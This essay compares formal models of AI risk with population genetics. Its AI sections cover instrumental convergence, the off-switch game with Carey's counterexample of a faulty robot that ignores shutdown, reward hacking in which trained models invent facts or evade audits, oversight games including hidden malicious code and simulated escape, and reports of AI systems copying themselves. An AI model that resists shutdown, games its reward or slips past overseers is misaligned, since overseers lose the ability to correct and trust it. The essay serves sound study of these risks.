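In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks and asks what follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are completely unknown. He assigns each way the world might turn out a number for how much Sia would like it. These numbers are independent random draws with the same average, and values above and below that average are equally likely.

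Gallow proves that in a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. Suppose Sia could keep calculating the digits of pi or pause to turn humanity into raw materials. More materials might help with the calculation, but Sia might also dislike interrupting it. Many formal models leave out this possibility because value in them depends only on where an agent ends up, not on which choice brought it there. Gallow thinks real agents face decisions in which both can matter.

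Biases do appear in other decisions, and Gallow finds three:

1. When there are at least three options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The value of an option that might lead to many different worlds is an average of many random draws, so it is rarely the highest. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three options, their chances are 38, 33 and 29 percent.
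2. Sia tends to favour choices that allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, today's prize is the best of the five only one time in five. This is the same reasoning as at the junction, so Gallow confirms the central idea of the 2021 theorem.
3. Sia tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and new desires would make it choose the first one. Changing its desires leads to one possible result, while keeping them leads to the better of two. If all three values are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping them is best two times in three.

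Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that none of this amounts to a drive to survive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. All but one of the possible plans start with pulling the trigger, so if Sia chooses a whole plan in advance, it is much more likely to play, other things being equal. Sia is biased towards choices that may lead to further choices, even if they may also lead to its death.

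The biases don't clearly favor getting rid of people, either. Sia might face fewer choices in a world without humans, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that there are more plans for gaining power, which makes Sia more likely to choose one, but that these plans also leave more to chance, which makes Sia less likely to choose one. He had no idea which effect would be larger.

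Gallow concludes that the claim of instrumental convergence contains some truth but is "mostly false", and that the biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. An option can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. In his example, people asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. But he also proves that in a decision with n options, Sia has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one, which is 25 percent for three options and 12.5 percent for four. So if a harmful plan is one of a few options and the desires really are random, the chance that Sia chooses it is too high to dismiss. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias he considers best supported, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

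### Positions that power can't rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is more sympathetic to the original claim. Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, and agrees that the existing theorems rest on quite specific assumptions. Turner and colleagues, for example, assume that an agent adds up rewards from one step to the next. Tarsney assumes only that the agent assigns a value to each final outcome and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. In his model, a position is more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

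If one position allows everything that another does and something more, an agent with random values is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first also widens the range of possibilities in every direction, as extra money roughly does, then practically every agent that prefers anything to anything else will choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it. Gallow had dismissed similar results as uninteresting, because an ability gained without giving anything up is useful only in the trivial sense that a free birthday candle is. Tarsney answers that such results can still describe real choices approximately, but he concedes that real options almost always close off some possibilities while opening others.

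He then proves that no way of measuring power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown values will choose. Imagine four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. Another lets it raise any one of them to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. The better position depends on how hard the agent is to please:

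| Agent's values | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent wants protection against the one bad outcome if it likes almost everything else, and a better chance of the one good outcome if it likes almost nothing else. To predict its choice, we need to know something about where its values came from.

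The exception that matters most for AI risk is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind could be in a better position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining almost complete control, and much less informative if they have many rivals, as powerful people do today.

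This is probably the best reply to Thorstad's complaint about degree, because it explains why an agent might want a catastrophic amount of power and not merely some. But an agent may not seek power if its prospects without it are already very good or if seeking it has very large downsides. An agent that cared about people would count their loss of control as a very large downside, so the disagreement again depends on how well training instils such values.

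Tarsney also answers the objection about relabelled goals. He says random goals represent what people know about an agent before they have evidence about its training. If they can't be sure that training has removed the tendency to seek power, they shouldn't be extremely confident that the agent is safe. He adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is a fair point about how much evidence a developer should want, but it doesn't show that the chance is anywhere near 50 percent, and he doesn't argue that real goals will be close to random. He also doesn't assume that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would all give way to whoever spoke up first, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

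### A robot that is unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examined a narrower verbal argument, that a robot with almost any task has a reason to disable its off switch. Stuart Russell, a co-author, has put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Others had replied that a robot would resist being switched off only if someone programmed it to value its own survival.

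In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It has a plan worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot can carry out the plan immediately, which bypasses the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth 4 with probability 3/4 and −6 with probability 1/4. Acting immediately is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 on average. If the robot waits, a human who always decides correctly will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 3 on average. The robot gains 1.5 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for such a human, and that it gains whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

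The result weakens if people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 3 − 4.5e, which beats acting only if e is below one third. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 4 has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance of error makes waiting worse than acting. Acting without waiting can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

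The coffee argument therefore needs a further assumption, which is that the robot takes its goal for granted. This is a real correction, and a hopeful one, because it suggests a way to design a robot that doesn't resist. The uncertainty has to be of the right kind, however, as Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed with a counterexample. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot tries to learn a human's goals while helping to achieve them.)

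Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot is just as unsure about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it.

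In 5 percent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so a loss of 50 to the human in those cases averages out to 2.5 across all cases. Even with perfect instructions, the average result is about −1. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. In the terms of the off-switch game, it assigns zero probability to the plan being harmful, so it has no reason to treat the human's command as a useful warning.

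Carey then tried some obvious repairs. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can ask for the safe action and switch the robot off if it does something else. This is worth 0.9 on average, since nine robots in ten work properly and produce 1. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the switch isn't available, the human again loses on average. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't work either, because a large reward makes a properly working robot shut down too, and then no work gets done.

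The theorem is still correct, since it assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about what the human might want. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when assumptions of this kind have failed. *Human Control* (2023) later gave four conditions that together guarantee that such a robot shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the human has observed. Researchers have also looked for designs that don't depend on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by Elliott Thornley for an agent that is neutral between running for a shorter and a longer time.

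### Corrections without a forecast

Formal models tested the logic of these arguments without any observations of advanced AI. Someone who says that agents with almost any goal will seek power now has to say which goals count as different, how far ahead the agents look, and whether they care about anything besides the final outcome. Someone who says that uncertainty makes a robot safe has to say what the robot is uncertain about. Taylor's result similarly made people arguing about altruism specify their assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues weakened an argument for danger, while Carey weakened an argument for safety.

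The models have not shown how likely a catastrophe is. At the junction, the chance that an agent chooses the harmless exit is 25 percent with one shutdown state and 97 percent with Dreamland, and both calculations are correct. To choose between them, we need to know what real AI systems value and which outcomes they treat as different. Gallow and Tarsney both find a preference for more options when goals are random, but Gallow calls instrumental convergence mostly false, while Tarsney stresses that it is partly true. More algebra probably won't settle that disagreement, because it is largely about which desires and opportunities future systems will have. Gallow calls for careful empirical work on what those desires are likely to be, and on whether the systems will have desires at all.

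## Populations in which predictions can be tested

Biologists can do the kind of empirical work on living populations that Gallow wants done on AI. The best-known successes concern the ratio of sons to daughters. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) reports that biologists regard the close fit between observed sex ratios and theory as a triumph. According to the paper, Darwin came close to explaining sex ratios but never did.

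### Hamilton's formula

R.A. Fisher explained in 1930 why most species have about as many sons as daughters. Every animal has one father and one mother, so where males are scarce, as among stalk-eyed flies, a son has more offspring on average than a daughter. Parents who produce extra sons then have more grandchildren, until the numbers of males and females are equal again.

Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In 1967 W.D. Hamilton asked what happens if they don't. In many small wasps, a few mothers lay their eggs in the same place, such as a fig. The offspring mate there, and only the daughters fly away. Brothers then compete with each other for mates, so a mother gains little from having many sons.

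Suppose two mothers share a patch and each has 20 offspring. A mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. If both mothers have 10 sons and 10 daughters, each scores 20. If one switches to 5 sons and 15 daughters, her sons are a third of the males and mate with a third of the 25 females. She scores 15 + 8.3 = 23.3, so equal numbers of sons and daughters can't last. If both mothers have 5 sons, each scores 30, and a mother who changes to 4 or 6 sons scores only about 29.8.

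The general case works the same way. If n mothers share a patch and the others produce a fraction r of sons, a mother who produces a fraction x has a success per offspring of

(1 − x) + x × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] / [x + (n − 1)r].

The first term counts her daughters, and the second is her sons' share of all the females. At the stable ratio, a small change in x brings no gain. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero, and then x equal to r, gives

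r = (n − 1)/2n.

The predicted fraction of sons is therefore 0.25 for two mothers and 0.4 for five, and it approaches Fisher's 0.5 as the number of mothers grows. For one mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

Wasps and spider mites are convenient for testing this because a mother can control the sex of her offspring. Fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. With this genetic system, inbreeding also raises a mother's relatedness to her daughters relative to her sons, which lowers the predicted fraction of sons for two mothers from 0.25 to about 0.21.

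### Wasps and mites

John Werren tested an extension of the theory in 1980 with a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Sometimes a second wasp uses a pupa that already contains another female's eggs. Suppose the first wasp has left 2 sons and 18 daughters, and the second adds two eggs. If both are sons, they make up half the males and mate with nine females, which gives her a score of 9. One son and one daughter would give her about 7.3. If she adds 20 eggs instead, her best choice is four or five sons. Werren found that second wasps produced mostly sons when they laid few eggs, and a smaller proportion of sons when they laid more.

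Fig wasps offer a natural experiment because the mothers crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and usually die inside, so a researcher can count the mothers and offspring. The proportion of sons rises with the number of mothers, as Hamilton predicted. However, Greeff and Kjellberg report Steven Orzack's objection that many studies of this pattern used average sex ratios and did not determine what individual females do. If half the mothers in shared figs produced 10 percent sons and the other half 40 percent, the average would be 25 percent, although no mother followed Hamilton's formula.

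A fig wasp may also produce roughly the predicted proportion of sons without responding to her rivals. If she lays her sons first and has room for fewer eggs in a crowded fig, sons will make up a larger share of her eggs. A good match between prediction and data is therefore better evidence about which proportion selection favours than about how the wasp produces it.

Comparisons in the wild do not establish that competition between brothers caused the bias, since figs with many mothers differ from other figs in several ways. Emilie Macke and colleagues tested this in 2011 by evolving spider mites in the laboratory. They divided mites from one population into separate lines and kept them under three levels of competition between brothers for up to 54 generations. The final sex ratio matched the prediction at each level. Herre, Shuker and West (2011), in *Social evolution*, called the result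 a clear demonstration that evolutionary theory can make successful quantitative predictions.

Females from the lines with the strictest competition also became less able to adjust their sex ratio to new conditions, which Hamilton's formula doesn't cover. In a later experiment with the same species, researchers varied how the mites dispersed. The resulting sex ratios contradicted the theory, and the scale of competition made little difference. Researchers can study the mites again to find out which of the theory's assumptions failed.

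### Decades without suitable data

Most of population genetics had nothing comparable for a long time. Richard Lewontin complained in a 1974 book that the field had been rich in theory but had almost no suitable facts to apply it to. He compared the theory to an elaborate machine for processing a raw material that nobody had managed to mine.

Geneticists lacked data on allele frequencies at ordinary genes. They could follow alleles with visible effects, such as those for eye colour in fruit flies, and a few others, such as those for human blood groups, but they could not tell whether these genes were typical. As a result, they could not test whether most animals carry two identical copies of nearly every gene, as Hermann Muller expected, or whether variation is common because selection often preserves it, as Theodosius Dobzhansky expected.

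In 1966 Lewontin and John Hubby published a way to do so, called protein electrophoresis, and Harry Harris did similar work on human enzymes. A change in a gene can alter the electric charge of the protein it encodes. Lewontin and Hubby ground up fruit flies, placed the extract in a gel and passed a current through it. Proteins with different charges travelled different distances, and a stain showed where they had stopped. This revealed which alleles a fly carried, including those with no visible effect. Of the 18 genes Lewontin and Hubby examined, about 30 percent varied within a typical population, and an average fly had two different alleles at about 12 percent of the genes.

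Biologists found far more variation than Muller had expected, but their measurements didn't explain it. Motoo Kimura argued in 1968 that most differences between proteins have no effect on survival and become common or rare by chance. Defenders of selection could explain much of the same data. Lewontin also complained that when biologists finally applied the theory to data, they got nothing useful from it. Besides data, they needed models whose predictions differed in ways the data could reveal.

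Models of speciation, the splitting of one species into two, are still hard to test. The process often takes many thousands of generations, and it depends on how strongly animals preferred mates of their own kind when the split began. Biologists can measure the preferences of living animals, but those may have changed a great deal since then. Even when a model can show that a species could split without a geographical barrier, biologists may still disagree about how many species have split this way.

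So the sex-ratio work is biology at its best, but the field as a whole had much less access to data than Cowen's comparison suggests. Biologists needed electrophoresis to learn how much genetic variation there was, although Hardy and Weinberg had done their calculation without it.

### Present systems and the target system

In some ways AI models are better experimental subjects than mites. Macke and colleagues had to wait 54 generations, and no two of their mites were the same. An AI researcher can copy a model exactly, run it a thousand times from the same starting point, or retrain it with one condition changed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) even examines a population of misbehaving agents, about 1,200 of which used an unsanctioned message board during the hacking of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

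But the verbal argument is about agents so capable that people could no longer correct or stop them, and nobody has observed one. Scientists therefore can't directly test a model's predictions about such agents, which some alignment researchers call the problem of epistemic access. Similarly, a doctor trying to cure a disease that hasn't appeared yet would have no patients to take samples from or try drugs on, and would have to work from other diseases. Trial and error is also risky, because the first serious failure may leave no chance for a second attempt.

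Experiments on present systems can still be useful, but researchers have to argue separately that a result will carry over to future systems. Biologists face a milder form of this problem when they test a gene drive in caged mosquitoes before any release, because the wild mosquitoes already exist and biologists can study them.

Logic can sometimes provide the link. In theoretical computer science, a proof that an easy version of a problem has no solution also rules out a solution to any harder version. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to human values, arguing that if it is hard to give an AI a fixed goal, it must be at least as hard to give it a goal that changes as people change. The step is valid if the second problem is harder, which others dispute. An AI that keeps asking people what they want might handle a changing goal more easily than a fixed one that its designers got wrong.

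### Reward that outruns quality

The most direct tests so far concern the claim that an AI trained on an imperfect measure of what people want will eventually score well on that measure while serving people badly. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like an answer. Its score is a proxy for real quality. As training raises the score, quality may stop improving or get worse.

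Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2023. People are too slow and costly to rate millions of answers, so, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes, a fixed "gold" reward model took their place. Its scores counted as the truth, and the proxy was a separate model trained to imitate it. When the researchers drew many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gain in true reward followed the curve

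d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. The constants a and b come from the data. True reward rises at first, peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues found this curve by fitting it to measurements, so it wasn't a prediction from a formal model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, true reward can change direction at most once as pressure on the proxy increases. A measured curve with two peaks would show that the conditions had failed. But the theorem is compatible with both steady improvement and a peak, so it is little help in predicting how much danger to expect.

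*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a test on legal reasoning in which the proxy rewarded surface features of an answer. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. This agrees with the paper's proposition that once a model has found a strategy that satisfies the proxy, correctness no longer affects what it learns. This was an easy test for the proposition to pass, because a proxy that rewards surface features does little to encourage correctness.

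Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) took a greater risk of being wrong in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They borrowed predictions from the economics of regulation and fixed their hypotheses and decision rules before running each experiment. In their analogy, the model in training is a firm and the reward model is its regulator. "Rent" is the part of the proxy reward that true quality doesn't support. They trained small Qwen and Llama models (one to two billion parameters). They used two larger reward models to define true quality, and checked the results by having language models from another family compare answers.

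After 600 training steps, between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy reward was rent. True quality levelled off but barely fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point. The form of the rent depended on the reward model. The reward model built on Qwen gave high scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97 to 100 percent of test questions. The reward model built on Llama gave high scores to answers that looked diligent. Models trained on it left 67 or 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, and typically explained how to look the answer up.

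Two of the borrowed predictions failed. One came from George Stigler's theory of regulation, which suggests that regulators who come from an industry end up serving it. By analogy, a model should find it easier to exploit a reward model from its own family. Reward models scored their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but this advantage existed before training and did not make exploitation easier. At equal distance from the starting point, the share of the gain that was rent differed by 0.002 between same-family and mixed pairs, with an uncertainty of about ±0.1.

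The other failure concerned punishment. In Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, deterrence depends on the expected fine, so a 2 percent chance of a fine of 50 should work as well as a 20 percent chance of a fine of 5. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of answers, replaced their proxy reward with true reward, and fined them in proportion to their excess rent. The expected fine was the same throughout:

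| Chance of an audit | Size of fine | How often judges preferred the trained model to the original |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits worked better, and Wang and colleagues think this is partly because of the training method. Becker's criminal knows the odds and weighs them, whereas a model in training learns only from the fines that happen to occur, and a few enormous ones can dominate an update. Frequent audits also add more true reward to training, which might explain some of the difference. To check, they ran audits without fines at a rate of 5 percent, which gave an improvement of only 1.4 points, but they did not repeat this at 20 percent.

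This is fairly close to what biologists did with mites. An explicit assumption led to a prediction, the prediction failed in repeated runs, and the failure pointed to the assumption that was probably at fault. The evidence comes from small models trained with one method. A system that knew the audit rules and could plan around them might behave more like Becker's criminal than these models did. When Wang and colleagues audited only suspicious answers, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for suspicion. The excess was too uncertain to show that the models had learned to evade the audits.

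### Errors and overseers

Another measurable assumption is that a capable but faulty agent will pursue the wrong goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. In an artificial environment, variance came to account for most of the error as the models grew. If future agents fail in this way, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like a plan to take power. Extending the result that far is a guess, but researchers can easily track the share of error that comes from variance by giving the same model the same task many times.

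In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to model quantitatively a common plan for controlling very capable systems, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, and rate both sides with Elo scores, as in chess. A 400-point lead gives a side ten-to-one odds of winning.

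They assumed that skill at any such game stays flat until a model can play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model plays perfectly. They tested this with a game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the ratings broadly followed the expected curve, with some deviations among the weaker models.

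The theory predicts how often a chain of overseers will succeed. Suppose the system to be controlled is 500 points more capable than the trusted model, but overseers have a 200-point advantage over equally capable opponents. If each point of ability adds one point of skill, a trusted model overseeing the system directly is 300 points behind and wins 15 percent of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each overseer is only 50 points behind and wins 43 percent of the time. Both have to win, so the chance of success is 18 percent. With two evenly spaced intermediate models, three overseers each have to win, with a 55 percent chance each, and the chance of success falls to 16 percent.

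Engels and colleagues then had language models play four more realistic games. In debates, judges improved with general ability but debaters did not, which is encouraging. In the game of hiding malicious code, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did, mainly because their code worked more often rather than because they hid it better. They used the fitted lines to calculate the chance that oversight would succeed, with the best number of steps, against a system 400 points above the trusted model. It was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for malicious code and 9.4 percent for a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who flips a coin is right half the time.

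Engels and colleagues used the games to test single steps and did not run whole chains. Their formula multiplies the steps' success rates, which assumes that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other. For instance, an overseer that missed a flaw in one model would then rely on that model to find the same flaw in its successor. The predictions are untested, as Hamilton's formula was before anyone had counted the wasps, but a laboratory could test them with existing models in a few weeks or months.

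### Whether AI systems evolve

All these experiments treat AI models as things to measure. If models also evolve in the biologist's sense, researchers could use the equations of population genetics instead of inventing new ones. In 1970, Lewontin set out the usual conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, some variants must leave more descendants than others, and offspring must resemble their parents.

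Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that AI agents meet all of these conditions because they differ in their algorithms, data and computing resources, developers adapt new versions from old ones, and agents that are accurate, cheap or good at preserving themselves are more likely to replace others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar conditions to prove a formal result about whole trained models. If descendants inherit much of their structure, if they vary, and if successful models are more likely to become the basis for new ones, then the models show heredity, variation and differential reproduction. The proof is very short because the conditions are almost the same as the conclusion. It is harder to determine how well real models meet those conditions.

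*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones developers had adapted from which. Models in the same family resembled each other, but two models adapted from the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its offspring. With random mutation, one would expect the opposite, since each sibling departs from the parent in its own direction. The changes to these models were fast and mostly in the same direction, presumably because developers want similar things.

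George Price showed in the 1970s that any change in a trait's average in a population is the sum of two parts, one from selection among parents and one from differences between parents and their offspring. Suppose AI models have an average score of 50 for ruthlessness, and the ones developers choose to build on have an average of 54. If copies are faithful, the next generation averages 54. If developers also train each copy to be less ruthless, lowering its score by 10, the next generation averages 44, even though selection favoured ruthlessness. Price's equation is correct in both cases because it is true by definition. Using it to predict anything requires knowing what the developers will do, which can't be learned from genetics.

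*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, reaches a similar conclusion without mathematics. They accept that AI may meet Lewontin's minimal conditions, but those conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient. Inheritance in AI is also less orderly than in animals, since developers borrow improvements from competitors and sometimes start from scratch. Boudry and Friederich call AI domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. They don't mean that it is safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI.

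In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Szathmáry is a biologist known for his work on the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of cells with a nucleus. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the three think the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity by itself may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how safe breeding would be in the meantime.

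Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to detect. Statistics support this, since a model that passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about one in a thousand. If people used that model a million times a day, it would then fail about a thousand times a day. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They admit that this ability did not come from evolution, but think it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

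Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. His main point is that a gene for deceptive colouring spreads because the deception works, whereas a deployed language model's future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems trying to survive.

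Boudry seems right about a single conversation but less clearly right about a series of models. If a company keeps the version that does best in its tests and builds the next one from it, a version selected because it hid its faults leaves descendants. *Task Ecologies* takes whole models as the units of selection for roughly this reason. A company could use the versions it already has to measure whether deception helps a model pass the tests, and whether its successors inherit the tendency after retraining.

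Self-copying alone would not show that Müller and colleagues are right either. *The Selfish Machine* mentions that most computer viruses reproduce at different rates but don't vary, so they spread without evolving. An ecosystem scenario would require copies that differ, pass on their differences, and spread at different rates because of them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess directly whether these conditions are met. They argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use until someone defines measurable thresholds for when a system of agents has become able to evolve.

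## Mechanisms that stay the same while they are modelled

A threshold for when AI can evolve is of little use if next year's systems work differently. Biologists rarely have this problem, because inheritance works much the same way from one century to the next. But for most of the nineteenth century they were wrong about how it works. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin's objection to Darwin, for example, was carefully argued but assumed the wrong mechanism.

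### Jenkin's argument

In *The Origin of Species*, an 1867 review of Darwin's book, Jenkin considered what would happen to a "sport", a rare animal born with a large and useful difference. In his example, a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed. A sport with twice the usual chance of survival still has only a 2 percent chance. If it survives, it will mate with an ordinary animal, and Jenkin assumed their young would be "intermediate", with one and a half times the usual chance. The next generation has one and a quarter times the usual chance, and after a few more generations the advantage is too small to notice.

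Jenkin also worked out that if all the sport's descendants kept its full advantage, however distant the ancestor, they would soon replace the old species. He said that this followed from "mere mathematics", but he thought such inheritance contrary to ordinary experience, because an animal that inherited everything undiluted might have to be big like its father and little like its mother. He saw that the outcome depended on how inheritance works, but he guessed the wrong mechanism.

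Jenkin's arithmetic also contained an error. He gave a surviving sport 100 young, but ten thousand survivors make five thousand couples, and at 100 young per couple the next generation is only half a million. The Big Questions' *Jenkin Off* (2009) points out that all life in Jenkin's model dies out after a few generations, and that the mathematician Arthur Sladen Davis corrected the error in a letter to *Nature* in 1871. With 200 young per couple, the population stays level, and a surviving sport has on average 3 surviving offspring, 7 or 8 surviving grandchildren and 17 surviving great-grandchildren. The number of descendants more than doubles each time their advantage halves, so blending spreads the advantage thinly across the population without destroying it.

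Davis needed no new observations to find this mistake, but hardly anyone noticed the letter. Rogers (2015), in *Rate of Adaptive Evolution under Blending Inheritance*, calls the letter the first coherent quantitative model of evolution and says it was forgotten for more than a century.

### How fast blending destroys variation

The correction did not rescue Darwin from the wider problem, which is that blending uses up the variation that selection needs. Fisher (1930), in *The Nature of Inheritance*, the first chapter of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, proved this in a few lines. Let x and y be the amounts by which two parents differ from the average height, counting only the heritable part. If inheritance blends, their offspring differs from the average by (x + y)/2. Fisher measured variation by the variance, which is the average of the squared differences. For the offspring,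 the squared difference is

(x² + 2xy + y²)/4.

If animals mate at random, xy averages zero, because a tall parent is as likely to have a short mate as a tall one. x² and y² each average V, the parents' variance. The offspring's variance is therefore (V + V)/4, or half of V. After ten generations, less than 0.1 percent of the original variance is left. A preference for similar mates would slow the loss, but even if mates resembled each other as closely as parents and children usually do, a quarter of the variance would disappear in each generation.

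Anyone who believed in blending inheritance therefore had to explain where all the new variation came from. Fisher calculated that almost every animal would have to be a mutant in many different traits. He thought this was why Darwin looked for causes of variation in food and changed living conditions. Darwin noticed that wheat, cattle and sheep were still among the most variable species even though people had domesticated them long ago, which didn't fit that explanation well.

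Hardy and Weinberg showed that Mendelian inheritance removes the difficulty. If two alleles have frequencies p and q, random mating produces the three possible pairs in the proportions p², 2pq and q² in every generation. Chance removes some variation in a finite population, but very slowly. Fisher calculated that a population of a million breeding animals would take about 1.4 million generations to lose half its variance by chance, compared with one generation under blending inheritance.

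Rogers calculated how much this affects the speed of evolution. Suppose a mutation that raises fitness by 1 percent appears in one animal in a population of 10,000. Under blending, it eventually raises the population's average fitness by about 0.000002 percent. Under Mendelian inheritance, it will probably disappear by chance, but it has a 2 percent chance of spreading to every animal. If it spreads, each animal has two copies and is 2 percent fitter, so the expected gain is 0.04 percent, which is 20,000 times as much. In general, Mendelian inheritance makes adaptive evolution faster by a factor of twice the population size. Victorian scientists also underestimated the age of the Earth by a factor of ten to a hundred, but Rogers points out that their theory of heredity misled them far more. Even with correct algebra, they would have concluded from it that evolution was thousands of times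 too slow.

Fisher thought that a theorist in the 1850s could have derived most of Mendel's scheme by reasoning alone, starting from the assumption that inheritance comes in particles. Darwin came close to that assumption in a letter of about 1857, in which he wondered whether fertilisation was a mixture of two individuals and "not true fusion". But Fisher added that the theorist would have needed breeding experiments to be confident that both parents contribute equally. He also thought the theorist would hardly have dared to assume that different genes are inherited independently, which is true of many genes but not of those close together on a chromosome.

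### Why Mendel's rule was so useful

An animal or plant with two different alleles of a gene passes each one to half its offspring on average. This rule holds for most genes in most species that reproduce sexually. Fisher, Haldane and Wright could use it without knowing what genes were made of. It also suited their equations, because it gives the next generation's alleles directly from the present ones.

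Mendelian inheritance has exceptions, but biologists could usually handle them by changing one part of the model. One exception is meiotic drive, in which an allele gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm of a carrier with one copy. Stalk-eyed flies have such alleles, called drivers. If a carrier with one copy passes on the driver with probability k instead of one half, the driver's frequency in the next generation is p² + 2pqk, where p is its current frequency and q is 1 − p, ignoring any effect on survival. When k is 0.9, a driver at 1 percent rises to about 1.8 percent in one generation. Lande and Wilkinson built the same kind of biased transmission into their model of the flies, and others have since used it to plan engineered gene drives.

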